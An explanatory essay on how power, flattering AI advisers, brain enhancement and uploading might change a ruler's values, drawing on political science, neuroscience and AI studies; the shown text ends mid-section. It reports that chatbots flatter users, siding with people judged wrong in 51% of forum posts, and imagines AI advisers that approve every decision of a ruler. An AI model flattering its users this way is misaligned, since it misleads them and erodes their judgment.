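In 2009 David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in the journal *Brain* that power can cause a personality disorder, which they called hubris syndrome. They attributed it to great success and years of power with little constraint. Its fourteen symptoms include seeing the world mainly as a place to win glory, identifying oneself with the nation, and feeling answerable to history or God rather than to colleagues. A diagnosis required at least three symptoms, including one of the five that belong to no established disorder. They reviewed the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years and diagnosed it in David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

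Hubris syndrome would be a real change in the person, since by definition it begins after the leader takes office. At least one symptom, wanting glory above all, concerns values. Owen and Davidson thought the syndrome usually fades when power ends, which fits c falling while a leader holds power and recovering afterwards.

But they diagnosed these leaders from biographies and the public record, knowing how each career had ended. In a biography, a gamble looks brave or reckless depending on whether it succeeded. Owen had also been a political opponent of Thatcher. A fairer test would have people score leaders' private letters and recorded conversations from before and during their time in office, without knowing whose words they were or when they dated from. Even that might not distinguish a leader who had grown arrogant from one who had always been arrogant and now had fewer people interrupting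 them.

Political scientists have compared far more rulers, though they observe conduct and have to guess at values. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), scored dictatorships year by year on how much the leader personally controlled appointments, the ruling party and the security forces. Leaders who survive tend to accumulate such control. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) suggests that this can happen even if a leader's desire for control never grows, because each power grab that his colleagues fail to punish weakens them and makes the next one safer.

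Findings on other conduct are patchier. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden (2015) found that economies did worse the longer a dictator had been in office, especially in Africa and the Near East. On risk-taking, Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam (2005) found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate military disputes, but this finding concerns age rather than years in office. Repression is the hardest to interpret, because a ruler who has already frightened the population may need to arrest fewer people.

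Comparing long-serving rulers with new ones can also make it look as if rulers' values drift when they don't. Suppose that 50 of 100 new dictators are ruthless and have a 5% chance each of losing power every year, while the other 50 are mild and have a 15% chance. After ten years, about 30 ruthless and 10 mild dictators remain, so the ruthless share has risen from 50% to 75% even though no one's values have changed.

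Researchers can avoid this by comparing each ruler with his own earlier years. But a ruler also ages a year with every year in office, so researchers can't separate the effects of tenure and age within one career. Separating them requires comparing rulers who took power at different ages, and a man who seizes a country at thirty probably differs in other ways from one who inherits it at sixty. For a ruler who doesn't age, only the effect of tenure would matter, and that effect is the harder of the two to isolate.

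Much remains uncertain even about a ruler as heavily documented as Mao Zedong. In 1958 he began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to transform Chinese farming and industry within a few years. Local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticising the campaign. Mao circulated the letter, had Peng dismissed, and renewed the campaign while the famine worsened.

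Mao's readiness to sacrifice people for the revolution was there from early on. In 1927, twenty-two years before he ruled China, he wrote that a revolution is not a dinner party and defended a period of terror in the countryside. This favours selection or release over value drift, which would mean that he had once cared about peasants and had come to care more about being right. He may also have believed some of the false harvest reports, or thought that he would lose his position if he gave way to Peng. Neither would require any change in what he ultimately cared about. To show that power changed Mao's values, a historian would need evidence of what he would have done with the same power in 1927, which no archive contains.

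### Rulers who need not hear bad news

Mao eventually retreated. At a conference of some seven thousand officials in early 1962, he accepted part of the blame, and for a time his colleagues ran the economy more cautiously. He still needed them to govern. All existing rulers need generals, officials and sometimes rivals, and these people bring unwelcome news, if only by failing to deliver what the ruler wants. A ruler with AI systems to carry out orders could do without these people and have an AI adviser that praises every decision.

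Chatbots already tend to side with the people who ask them for advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven AI models on requests for personal advice. The requests included 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the posts.

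They then had 800 people recall a real quarrel and discuss it for eight rounds with an AI instructed to treat their conduct as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which they told some participants that the advice came from a human. People liked the advice more when told this, but the flattery shifted their judgments of the quarrel about as much whether or not they were told it.

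The comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery alone, because the other AI actively disapproved. It may still be the right comparison for a ruler, because one who replaces a critic like Peng Dehuai with a flattering machine loses criticism as well as gaining flattery.

People also seem bad at recognising flattery that agrees with them. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that participants rated the flattering and critical AIs equally objective. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, who judged flattering chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Brief conversations with the flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves further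 above average in intelligence and empathy.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports milder results from a longer trial. The trial assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it twelve times over three weeks, usually something possibly unwise that they had done or were considering. Compared with the neutral AI, the flattering one did not reduce people's intellectual humility or make them rate themselves higher against the average person. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering AI did not make them worse at seeing the other side of a conflict.

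What did change was how people felt about other people. Users of the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. By the end they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. When another 500 people tried all three kinds, 54.6% chose to continue with the flatterer, mostly because it seemed to understand them. So flattery may do less to a ruler's character directly than through the company it displaces. (Whether long company with others makes a ruler kinder is a separate matter.)

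Flattery can also mislead someone who reasons well. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University (UNU), describes a model in which even a perfectly rational reasoner can spiral into false belief by consulting an agreeable AI. In a simple version, suppose a ruler thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a minister is plotting, and believes that the AI agrees with him three times as often when he is right as when he is wrong. If the AI actually always agrees, five consultations multiply his odds by 3⁵, or 243, and he ends up 96% sure. He may then have the minister shot without any change in his values. Any drift would come later, perhaps as he got used to having ministers killed.

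None of these experiments measured what people care about for its own sake, and the longest lasted three weeks. The participants were ordinary Americans with little power over anyone, and most had people at home who could tell them they were wrong. A ruler might respond less, having heard flattery for years and learned to discount it. He might also respond more, because he can dismiss the people who would correct him. The effects probably run in the same direction in rulers, but their size is unknown.

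A ruler could order the AI to be candid. He has good reason to want candor about facts, since he could lose the country over false harvest figures or a bad estimate of an enemy's strength. Accurate grain counts from an AI would have served Mao better than his officials' reports did. A secure ruler has less reason to want moral criticism, because he loses nothing he can notice by going without it and it is unpleasant to hear. In the user study *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective AI 3.66 out of 5 on respect, against 4.47 for the most flattering one. A ruler could therefore keep an AI that tells him accurately how many people are starving but assures him that he was right to take their grain.

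## Cognitive enhancement: what altering a brain does to what it values

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities with drugs, genetic changes, implants or links to computers. It acts on the brain itself, whereas a flattering adviser can affect a ruler's values only through what the ruler hears. Rulers would have a good reason to want enhancement. If AI systems do most of the governing, a ruler with an ordinary brain may not understand what those systems are doing, let alone be able to check it.

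A ruler who wants only to think faster and remember more may still end up with different values, because a brain does not keep values separate from everything else. A programmer could put a machine's goal and its knowledge in separate files, then improve the knowledge without changing the goal. But a person's concern for the hungry depends on knowing what hunger is like, on a habit of noticing it, and on feeling bad about it. An implant that improves memory or attention works on the same tissue, so it may change that concern too.

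### How better abilities could bring different values

The simplest way enhancement could change a ruler's values is through a side effect on motivation. Dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal to one another, helps people concentrate and learn, but it also makes things seem worth pursuing. A drug that raised a ruler's dopamine to sharpen his concentration might also make him keener on gambling or conquest.

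Enhancement could also upset the balance between drives that evolved together. Yudkowsky has argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they were, so strengthening one part changes how much influence the rest have. His example, taken from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, is Williams syndrome. People with it lack a small stretch of chromosome 7. They struggle with arithmetic and simple shapes, but they talk readily and are extraordinarily friendly, and as children they don't show the normal fear of strangers. The back of their cortex is smaller than usual, while the front is close to normal size. Deacon suggests that social signals from the front have more influence because they have less competition. Enlarging the front of a healthy brain might have a similar effect.

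Deacon may have the cause wrong. The missing stretch of DNA contains more than two dozen genes, and some of them seem to affect sociability directly. Either way, one small genetic change alters both what people can do and how they feel about strangers. But most very clever people have ordinary affections, so a brain can grow to have both high ability and a normal balance of drives. It is less clear that anyone could alter a particular sixty-year-old brain to have both.

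Finally, a more intelligent ruler would understand the world differently, and might find that an old value no longer refers to anything definite. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an agent's ontology is the set of things its model of the world contains. One of his examples is a machine that must keep a room at a certain temperature, and whose makers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

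In de Blanc's formal version, a utility function U scores every state in the old ontology, O₀. The agent then adopts a better ontology, O₁, whose states have no scores. He proposes a function φ that translates each state of O₁ into the state of O₀ it most resembles, or into a mixture of several. The agent can then score a new state s as U(φ(s)). De Blanc looks for the φ, and a translation in the other direction, that let each model match the other's predictions as closely as possible.

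He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The translation gave the new right-hand square a score of 1 and the others 0, which is what most people would expect.

The answer is this clean because the goal was at an end of the corridor, and the ends of the two corridors match. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given the new second square a score of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, because the middle square resembles the old second and third squares about equally. De Blanc's program also produced different translations from different random starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc, and adds that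 humans face ontological crises too and that we should find out how they resolve them.

A ruler who wants his ten million people to prosper has never had to decide whether he is counting bodies or minds, because each person has always had one of each. Then he learns how to copy and merge minds, and somebody makes 90 million copies of a contented clerk. If every mind counts as one of his people, the clerk and his copies make up 90% of them, and the ruler should govern mainly to suit the clerk. If only people born in the country count, the copies don't matter. If the clerk and his copies count as one person, they are still one in ten million, at least until the copies start to differ. When two citizens merge, it is similarly unclear whether the ruler has lost one subject, two or none.

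His old value fits all of these readings, and a policy that is excellent under one could be disastrous under another. More intelligence would help him see the possible readings, but he might still not know which one he had meant. It is unclear whether adopting one would be value drift, since his earlier self had no opinion about which was right.

The food and friendship that medieval people loved were easy to recognise in the modern picture of the world, like the ends of the corridor. Values that depend on what counts as a person, a nation or a death may be harder to carry over.

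### What happens to patients

The nearest thing to evidence on whether enhancement would change a ruler's values comes from patients whose brains doctors have altered to treat illness. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places electrodes deep in the brain and a device sends current through them, usually to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Philosophers have worried at length that DBS turns patients into different people. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen called this worry a bubble. Of 64 first-hand studies, 21 reported changes in personality, identity or the like, and they judged that only eight provided significant evidence. None of the eight had a control group. Original data remain scarce. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reviewed 77 papers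 from a ten-year period, of which 65 were reviews or opinion and two had original quantitative data.

Several replies came from people who treat or interview patients. Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, argue that most apparent changes are side effects of current reaching neighbouring regions, and that they disappear when the medical team adjusts the device. They had also asked patients to rank what they most wanted to be able to do, such as keep working or go to a grandson's football games. Most patients changed their rankings within three months, but these changes did not track how much the treatment had helped with each goal. Kubu and colleagues conclude that DBS did not change what the patients valued most. This doesn't quite follow, because the current might have reordered the goals in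 some way unrelated to progress toward them.

The same group later ran a better test, reported in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). Before surgery, patients named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, which included kindness, humour and integrity as well as mental and physical abilities. Patients and their care partners, mostly spouses, then rated how strongly the patient showed each one, before surgery and twice in the following year. After six months, 23 of the 49 patients who finished rated themselves at least one standard deviation higher on some characteristic, and four rated themselves lower on one. Partners rated 21 patients higher and four lower.

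A sizeable loss of concern for others should have been noticeable in this study, at least to the spouses. But everyone knew that the operation had taken place, and there was no untreated group for comparison. The study also measured whether patients acted kindly or honestly, not whether they still cared about kindness and honesty for their own sake. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* reports a less favorable change, mainly in impulse control: 40 patients scored lower on persistence after three months, and their relatives said that they had become less likely to think before acting.

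Even a clear change would be hard to interpret. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, point out that doctors can compare a patient with the stimulator on and off, but if both symptoms and personality change when it goes on, the current may have changed the personality directly or the patient may be reacting to feeling well. They think the cause matters less than whether the change is bad. But the cause does matter for predicting how stimulation would affect a healthy ruler, who has no illness to recover from.

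Drugs that imitate dopamine, known as dopamine agonists, have much clearer effects. With a manufacturer's support, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 randomly selected Parkinson's patients at North American clinics, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. MDedge reported that 17% of those taking dopamine agonists currently had a compulsion to gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex, compared with 7% of the others. For gambling alone, the figures were 3.5% and 1.6%.

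Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed Parkinson's patients and found that compulsions were more common with higher doses and longer use of dopamine agonists (*Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, 2018). After five years, 51.5% of patients who had taken these drugs had experienced a compulsion, compared with 12.4% of those who had never taken them (*Impulse-control disorders common in Parkinson's patients taking dopamine agonists*, The Pharmaceutical Journal). Doctors did not assign the drugs at random, but the link with dose makes a coincidence unlikely.

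Many of these patients hate what they are doing, which can be read as a sign that their values did not change. A German neurological guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, defines the disorder as a failure to resist an impulse that harms the person or others. A ruler might have the same craving without meeting that definition. If he shopped compulsively with public money, he would not go bankrupt, and without any personal loss he would have little reason to resist. After some years he might regard the craving as one of the things he cares about. He might also not notice it developing. One DBS patient whom Kubu and colleagues quote said that drugs, unlike the electrodes, "creep up on you, and you don't know what's happening".

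Antidepressants allow a cleaner test because researchers can assign them at random. In *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (2009), Tony Tang and colleagues gave 120 depressed adults paroxetine, 60 a placebo and 60 cognitive therapy. Compared with placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism (the tendency to worry and feel low) and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. So the drug seems to change personality more than lifting depression would explain, but the changes are largely in mood and sociability.

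An experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) comes closest to measuring values. About 175 healthy volunteers chose how much money to give up to spare themselves or a stranger painful electric shocks. People on a placebo gave up more to spare the stranger than themselves. A single dose of the antidepressant citalopram raised both amounts, while levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, removed the difference between them. If these effects lasted for years, most people would call them a change in values, but nobody knows whether effects seen after one dose would last. The review *Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson's disease* found only a few studies of moral judgment in patients who take levodopa for years.

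Psychedelic drugs may change people's picture of the world. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people before and after they took a psychedelic at a ceremony. In total, 866 people answered the survey at some point, but the comparison over time includes only 122. Those 122 people moved away from the belief that everything is physical, with an effect size of 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months, measured relative to how much individuals' changes varied. In a separate randomised trial, 30 depressed patients who took psilocybin shifted in the same direction, while 29 on an ordinary antidepressant did not.

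The drug may not have caused all of the change. In the survey, people's beliefs shifted more if they had felt emotionally in step with the rest of the group, particularly if they tended to conform. A later study by Nayak and colleagues found little or no change in such beliefs, according to *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*. These are also beliefs about reality, so a person could change them and still want the same things. But one of the beliefs people moved toward was that everything in the universe has some kind of mind. A ruler who wanted to prevent suffering, and who came to believe that rivers and stones have minds, would have to reconsider whose suffering he meant to prevent.

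### How far enhancement has got

Nobody can yet make a healthy adult much more intelligent. Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) combined trials of drugs that healthy people take to improve their thinking, and found average gains of 0.21 standard deviations for methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 for modafinil. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen urges people to work on reproductive biology and brain–computer interfaces to achieve much larger gains. Selecting or editing embryos might make a ruler's heir more intelligent, but not the ruler.

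In January 2026 Neuralink said that 21 people had joined the trials of its brain implant, which lets paralysed people control a computer by thinking. The implant mostly reads signals from the brain, and a device that only reads has less opportunity to disturb what its owner wants than one that sends current in. An implant that improved thought itself would probably have to both read signals and send current. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) tried this combination with a few epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential to memory. They recorded the activity during successful remembering and played similar patterns back, and the patients' recall improved by about a third.

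AI may speed up the development of brain enhancements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, although progress would be less explosive in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Brain enhancement is one of those fields, and its effects on values take the longest to test. Researchers can find out in an afternoon whether an implant improves memory, but they would need ten years to find out whether its owner will still care about the same people in ten years, unless they could simulate the brain accurately enough to predict this. An impatient ruler would probably get the implant before its long-term effects on values were known.

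### Whether intelligence moves values in a particular direction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so making a ruler more intelligent would not necessarily improve their values. It still might, if intelligent people see more clearly what is good. The thesis doesn't rule this out, because it is about which minds are possible, and a brilliant torturer could be possible even if most people became kinder as they became cleverer. Nor does it imply that a particular person's values would stay the same as their intelligence rose.

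Among unenhanced people, higher intelligence tends to go with more liberal views. Ian Deary and colleagues (2008) studied 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970 and found that those who had scored higher on intelligence tests at ten held more liberal and less racist views at thirty. Tobias Edwards and colleagues (2024) compared siblings in more than 300 families and found that those with higher scores tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian, which suggests that intelligence itself plays some part. But the link with prejudice is weak: Emma Onraet and colleagues (2015) combined 23 samples and found a correlation of −0.19, so differences in ability account for about 4% of the differences in prejudice.

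Even that may partly depend on which prejudices researchers ask about. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) used American survey data on attitudes toward a wider range of groups, including Christian fundamentalists and big business. People with high and low cognitive ability were about equally prejudiced, but against different groups.

The correlation of −0.19 between intelligence and prejudice is not a reliable guide to how a ruler would change after rising ten standard deviations in intelligence. Extrapolated linearly, it implies that the ruler would become 1.9 standard deviations less prejudiced, but few of the people in these studies can have been more than three standard deviations above average, and the relationship may flatten or reverse beyond that. Also, a bright child in modern Britain or America grows up among teachers and friends who mostly hold liberal views, and may simply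 learn those views faster. A dictator who becomes brilliant at sixty would be learning from different people, and may not pick up the same views.

More intelligence should help correct a ruler's bad attitudes when they depend on a mistake. A ruler who persecutes a minority because he thinks they spread disease may stop once he understands the evidence. But more intelligence may only make a ruler more effective at persecution if he does it because he enjoys it.

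### Enhancing slowly, with a way back

Someone could accept all of this and still think that a careful ruler runs little risk. DBS teams already work much as such a ruler would, starting from a known baseline, adjusting the current in small steps, and turning it down if something goes wrong. Another patient behaviour that alarmed the philosophers looks reassuring from this point of view, since the person who complained about drugs creeping up also said that with DBS, "I knew it was fixable". Yudkowsky grants that an AI that understood the brain well enough might find a gradual path to greater intelligence by changing each part together with everything that depended on it.

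The study by Merner and colleagues could serve as a model for assessing a ruler's upgrades. Before each upgrade, he would write down what he most feared losing, and people who knew him well would rate him on it afterwards. They would have to compare him with his original baseline as well as with his condition before the latest upgrade. The study counted only changes of at least one standard deviation, so if each upgrade were compared only with the one before, ten upgrades that each moved him a third of a standard deviation in the same direction would go uncounted, even though they left him more than three standard deviations from where he began.

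Precautions like these probably keep the risk small for a patient, who has doctors with the authority to act and a spouse who will complain. A ruler would have to give somebody else the power to switch off part of his brain, and then not take it back. In *Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn Me Down*, Philip Mosley and colleagues studied ten DBS patients who had developed behavioural or psychiatric symptoms. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2020), summarising the replies to their original paper in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, report that adjusting the current or moving the electrodes reduced the symptoms. Some of the patients and carers thought that stimulation had brought back a younger, more energetic self.

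Pugh and colleagues point out that the effects of most drugs wear off, so patients regularly see what life is like without them, but patients receiving deep brain stimulation (DBS) usually decide whether to continue while the current is on. A ruler could avoid this problem by switching his implant off once a year and deciding then whether to keep using it. But the unenhanced ruler would be judging someone much cleverer than himself. If the enhanced ruler had come to care less about his subjects for reasons the unenhanced one could not follow, neither would be in a good position to say whether this was reflection or drift.

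Switching off an enhancement may not bring the old values back quickly, or at all. *Half of those on Parkinson's drugs may develop impulse control problems* (Medical Xpress, 2018) reports that Corvol's team followed 30 Parkinson's patients with compulsions after they stopped taking dopamine agonists, and half still had problems a year later. A change in concepts might be harder to reverse. If an implant helped a ruler understand that minds can merge, and that he had never known what he meant by "my people", he would probably still remember this after surgeons removed it.

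## Uploading: what could be lost or changed in the copy

Uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. Surgeons can sometimes remove a brain implant, but an uploaded ruler would probably have no brain to go back to, because the most practical scanning methods cut the brain into slices. The uploaded mind would not age and could run faster than a brain, and anyone with the file could copy it.

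The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines that Stalin had uploaded himself in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks digital minds could keep exactly the same values for potentially millions of years. This is plausible for a stored file, but a running copy of a person has to change in order to form new memories.

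Uploading could change a ruler's values in three ways. The copy may be inaccurate from the start. An accurate copy may change because it lives in conditions no human has lived in. If the ruler makes many copies, the copies' values may diverge.

### From a brain to a running copy

The standard scheme for uploading comes from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Its main attraction is that nobody would need to understand how the brain works as a whole. The builders would need only a list of the brain's parts, a map of how they connect, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. So they could copy a ruler's concern for the hungry without knowing where in the brain it was, but they also wouldn't know if they had left it out.

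Technicians would first preserve the brain's structure with chemicals. This would end all brain activity and erase any information stored only as activity, but values would probably survive. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the copy to forget the time just before the scan. They doubt that much else would be lost, because people have recovered as themselves from comas, and from near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stopped their brain activity.

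Next, a machine cuts the brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope takes pictures of them. The pictures show the shapes of cells and where they touch, but very little of their chemistry. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that they reveal little about which signalling chemical a connection uses or which receptors pick it up. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can make out the connections, and it lets researchers label particular proteins. The builders later have to guess any chemistry that the scan misses.

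Software then traces each cell from slice to slice to reconstruct the wiring, and people correct its mistakes. By September 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains. In mice, they had mapped a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. The largest human sample was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

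The cost of mapping a brain is falling fast. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the tracing of its neurons another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI has since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging.

Random errors in tracing the brain's neurons might do no more harm than ordinary wear, but errors concentrated in one kind of cell would be worse. For example, the neurons that release dopamine have thin, heavily branched fibres. A program that tended to lose track of such fibres could damage the copy's motivation while leaving speech and most memories intact.

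The next step, working out how each connection behaves, is the hardest. Every connection in the model needs a strength and a rule for how that strength changes with use, and a wiring diagram supplies neither. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem. Recordings from the living brain would help, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with a few hundred. Builders copying a human would therefore have to fill most of the gaps with settings typical of other brains. That would make the copy more like the average person, so a tyrant's copy might be milder than the tyrant, and an unusually kind ruler's copy less kind.

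Before running the model, the builders must also decide how much detail to simulate. Most experts at the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap thought an emulation would need a level of detail between a network of neurons that send one another pulses and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations in each part of each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the network would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second and the model with chemistry about 10²⁵. Hardware that can run one copy with full chemistry could in principle run ten million simple copies, so a ruler would be strongly tempted to leave the chemistry out.

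Much of a person's motivation might be lost if an emulation left out the brain's chemistry. The roadmap lists more than 200 known neuromodulators, substances that adjust how neurons respond, and says an emulation would probably have to include all their interactions, because they affect mood and learning. Zanichelli and colleagues found that brain models still mostly omit neuromodulators. Some Parkinson's patients started gambling after taking drugs that imitate dopamine, even though their brains' wiring was the same as before.

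Finally, the copy needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated. People deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days, and Sandberg and Bostrom think a human upload's long-term well-being might require a simulated world almost indistinguishable from the real one. A programmer also has to set the copy's hormone levels. The testosterone level might influence how the copy governs, since power had more effect on the Swiss business students with high testosterone.

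Existing models are far from reproducing a human mind. Simulations of worms and their bodies reproduce a few basic behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain predict how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal.

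AI could bring that date forward, but probably more by speeding up the mapping than the other work. Preserved tissue lasts, so more microscopes and better software can map it as fast as money allows. Slow changes in living brains would still take years to study, as with implants. A ruler might therefore be able to buy a copy that talks and thinks like him well before anyone knows whether it will keep wanting what he wants.

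### Why a faulty copy could pass its tests

Sandberg and Bostrom propose several standards for successful emulation. By one of them, a copy emulates a particular person if its activity resembles that of the person's brain more than that of any other brain. A copy of a ruler could meet this standard without keeping all his values. It could have his memories, his temper and only half his concern for other people, and still resemble him more than it resembled anyone else.

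A stricter standard is a personalised Turing test, in which people who know the ruler well can't tell whether he or the copy is answering their questions. But people recognise their friends largely by shared memories, turns of phrase and habits, so the test could miss a change in values. A copy that had stopped caring about the hungry would remember having cared and know what the ruler used to say about them. It would also have a good reason to repeat those views if the testers were going to switch off any copy that failed.

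Such tests are also short, so they could miss slow processes in the brain. Neurons grow and retract branches over months, which is probably important for learning, according to the roadmap. The roadmap also says builders could probably ignore the birth of new neurons if the copy has to be faithful for only a few days, but a ruler would want it to stay faithful for longer.

A small model shows how much a short test can miss. Let v be the strength of a ruler's concern for others. It fades at a rate k, while the company of other people renews it by a steady amount a each year:

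dv/dt = a − kv

Concern settles at a/k, where renewal balances fading. Suppose k is 0.1 a year, and the ruler's concern settled at that level long ago. The copy is accurate except that its k is 0.2. Its concern will fall by 0.2% during a week of tests, too little for any friend to detect, by 43% after ten years, and eventually by half.

Testers would catch some errors in the learning rules. Within weeks, they would notice if the copy couldn't learn new names or pick up a language. They could also run the copy fast, so that it lived through ten years in a few days, and they would see its concern fall. But they couldn't tell whether the builders had made a mistake or the ruler would have changed in the same way. They couldn't compare the copy with his brain because the scan destroyed it, and even if it had survived, it would have aged only those few days.

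### An accurate copy in strange conditions

Even if the builders make no mistakes, philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person as the ruler. They often discuss a case made famous by Derek Parfit, in which a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. The answer matters a great deal to a ruler deciding whether to undergo the scan, but less to his subjects, because the copy will govern them either way and they are affected by whether it has the same values.

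Even a perfect copy might not keep those values for long, because it could live much faster than a human. An upload that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of a society of uploads, or "ems", expects this speed to be typical. At that speed, a calendar day feels like about 2.7 years, and if a human minister takes a minute to answer a question, the uploaded ruler experiences a wait of nearly 17 hours.

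Sandberg's estimate that dictators would reign only four years longer without ageing is then much less reassuring. Human rivals plot in calendar time, while the ruler's values change in subjective time. An ordinary reign of 16 years would give a fast upload 16,000 years of experience. Three centuries would take under four months, and if change accumulates without limit, almost nothing of what once set the ruler's values apart would remain by then. (Rivals who were themselves uploads or AI systems could plot faster too, so this applies mainly to a ruler whose enemies are still biological.)

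The uploaded ruler could slow down to talk to people, but he would want to run fast to keep up with the AI systems working for him. While running fast, his only company would be those systems, other fast uploads and copies of himself. If he turned unkind, only friends who had also uploaded could object in time.

The upload would also not need to feel hungry, tired or ill. A ruler who last felt hunger six hundred subjective years ago might still believe hunger is terrible, but the belief might move him less.

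Uploading would also change what death means to a ruler. Hanson thinks that uploaded minds with saved copies would fear death less than people do and would instead fear "mind theft", in which someone steals a copy to enslave or torture it. Such a ruler might worry less about assassins and more about the technicians who maintain his files, and his subjects could notice the difference even if his values stayed the same.

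Hanson also argues that minds age even in hardware that never wears out, because brains, like other complex systems that adapt, become inflexible as they fit themselves to particular surroundings. He expects that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. If he is right, an old upload's values might hardly change. That would protect good values as well as bad ones, but it would also prevent reflection, because a mind too rigid to learn a new job probably couldn't accept a good moral argument either.

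In Hanson's world, minds that become too rigid for their jobs lose them to competitors. A ruler without competitors could stay on, and if he ran at 1,000 times normal speed, he might become too rigid within a few months of taking power. He could restart from a younger saved copy if he was still willing. But Hanson infers this rigidity from how other complex systems behave, and nobody knows whether a brain with centuries of memories would become rigid, forget its earlier self or stop working.

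### Copies that grow apart

Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems (brain emulations), partly because a leader could put copies of himself in positions of trust. If his whole inner circle were copies, he would seem well protected against a palace coup.

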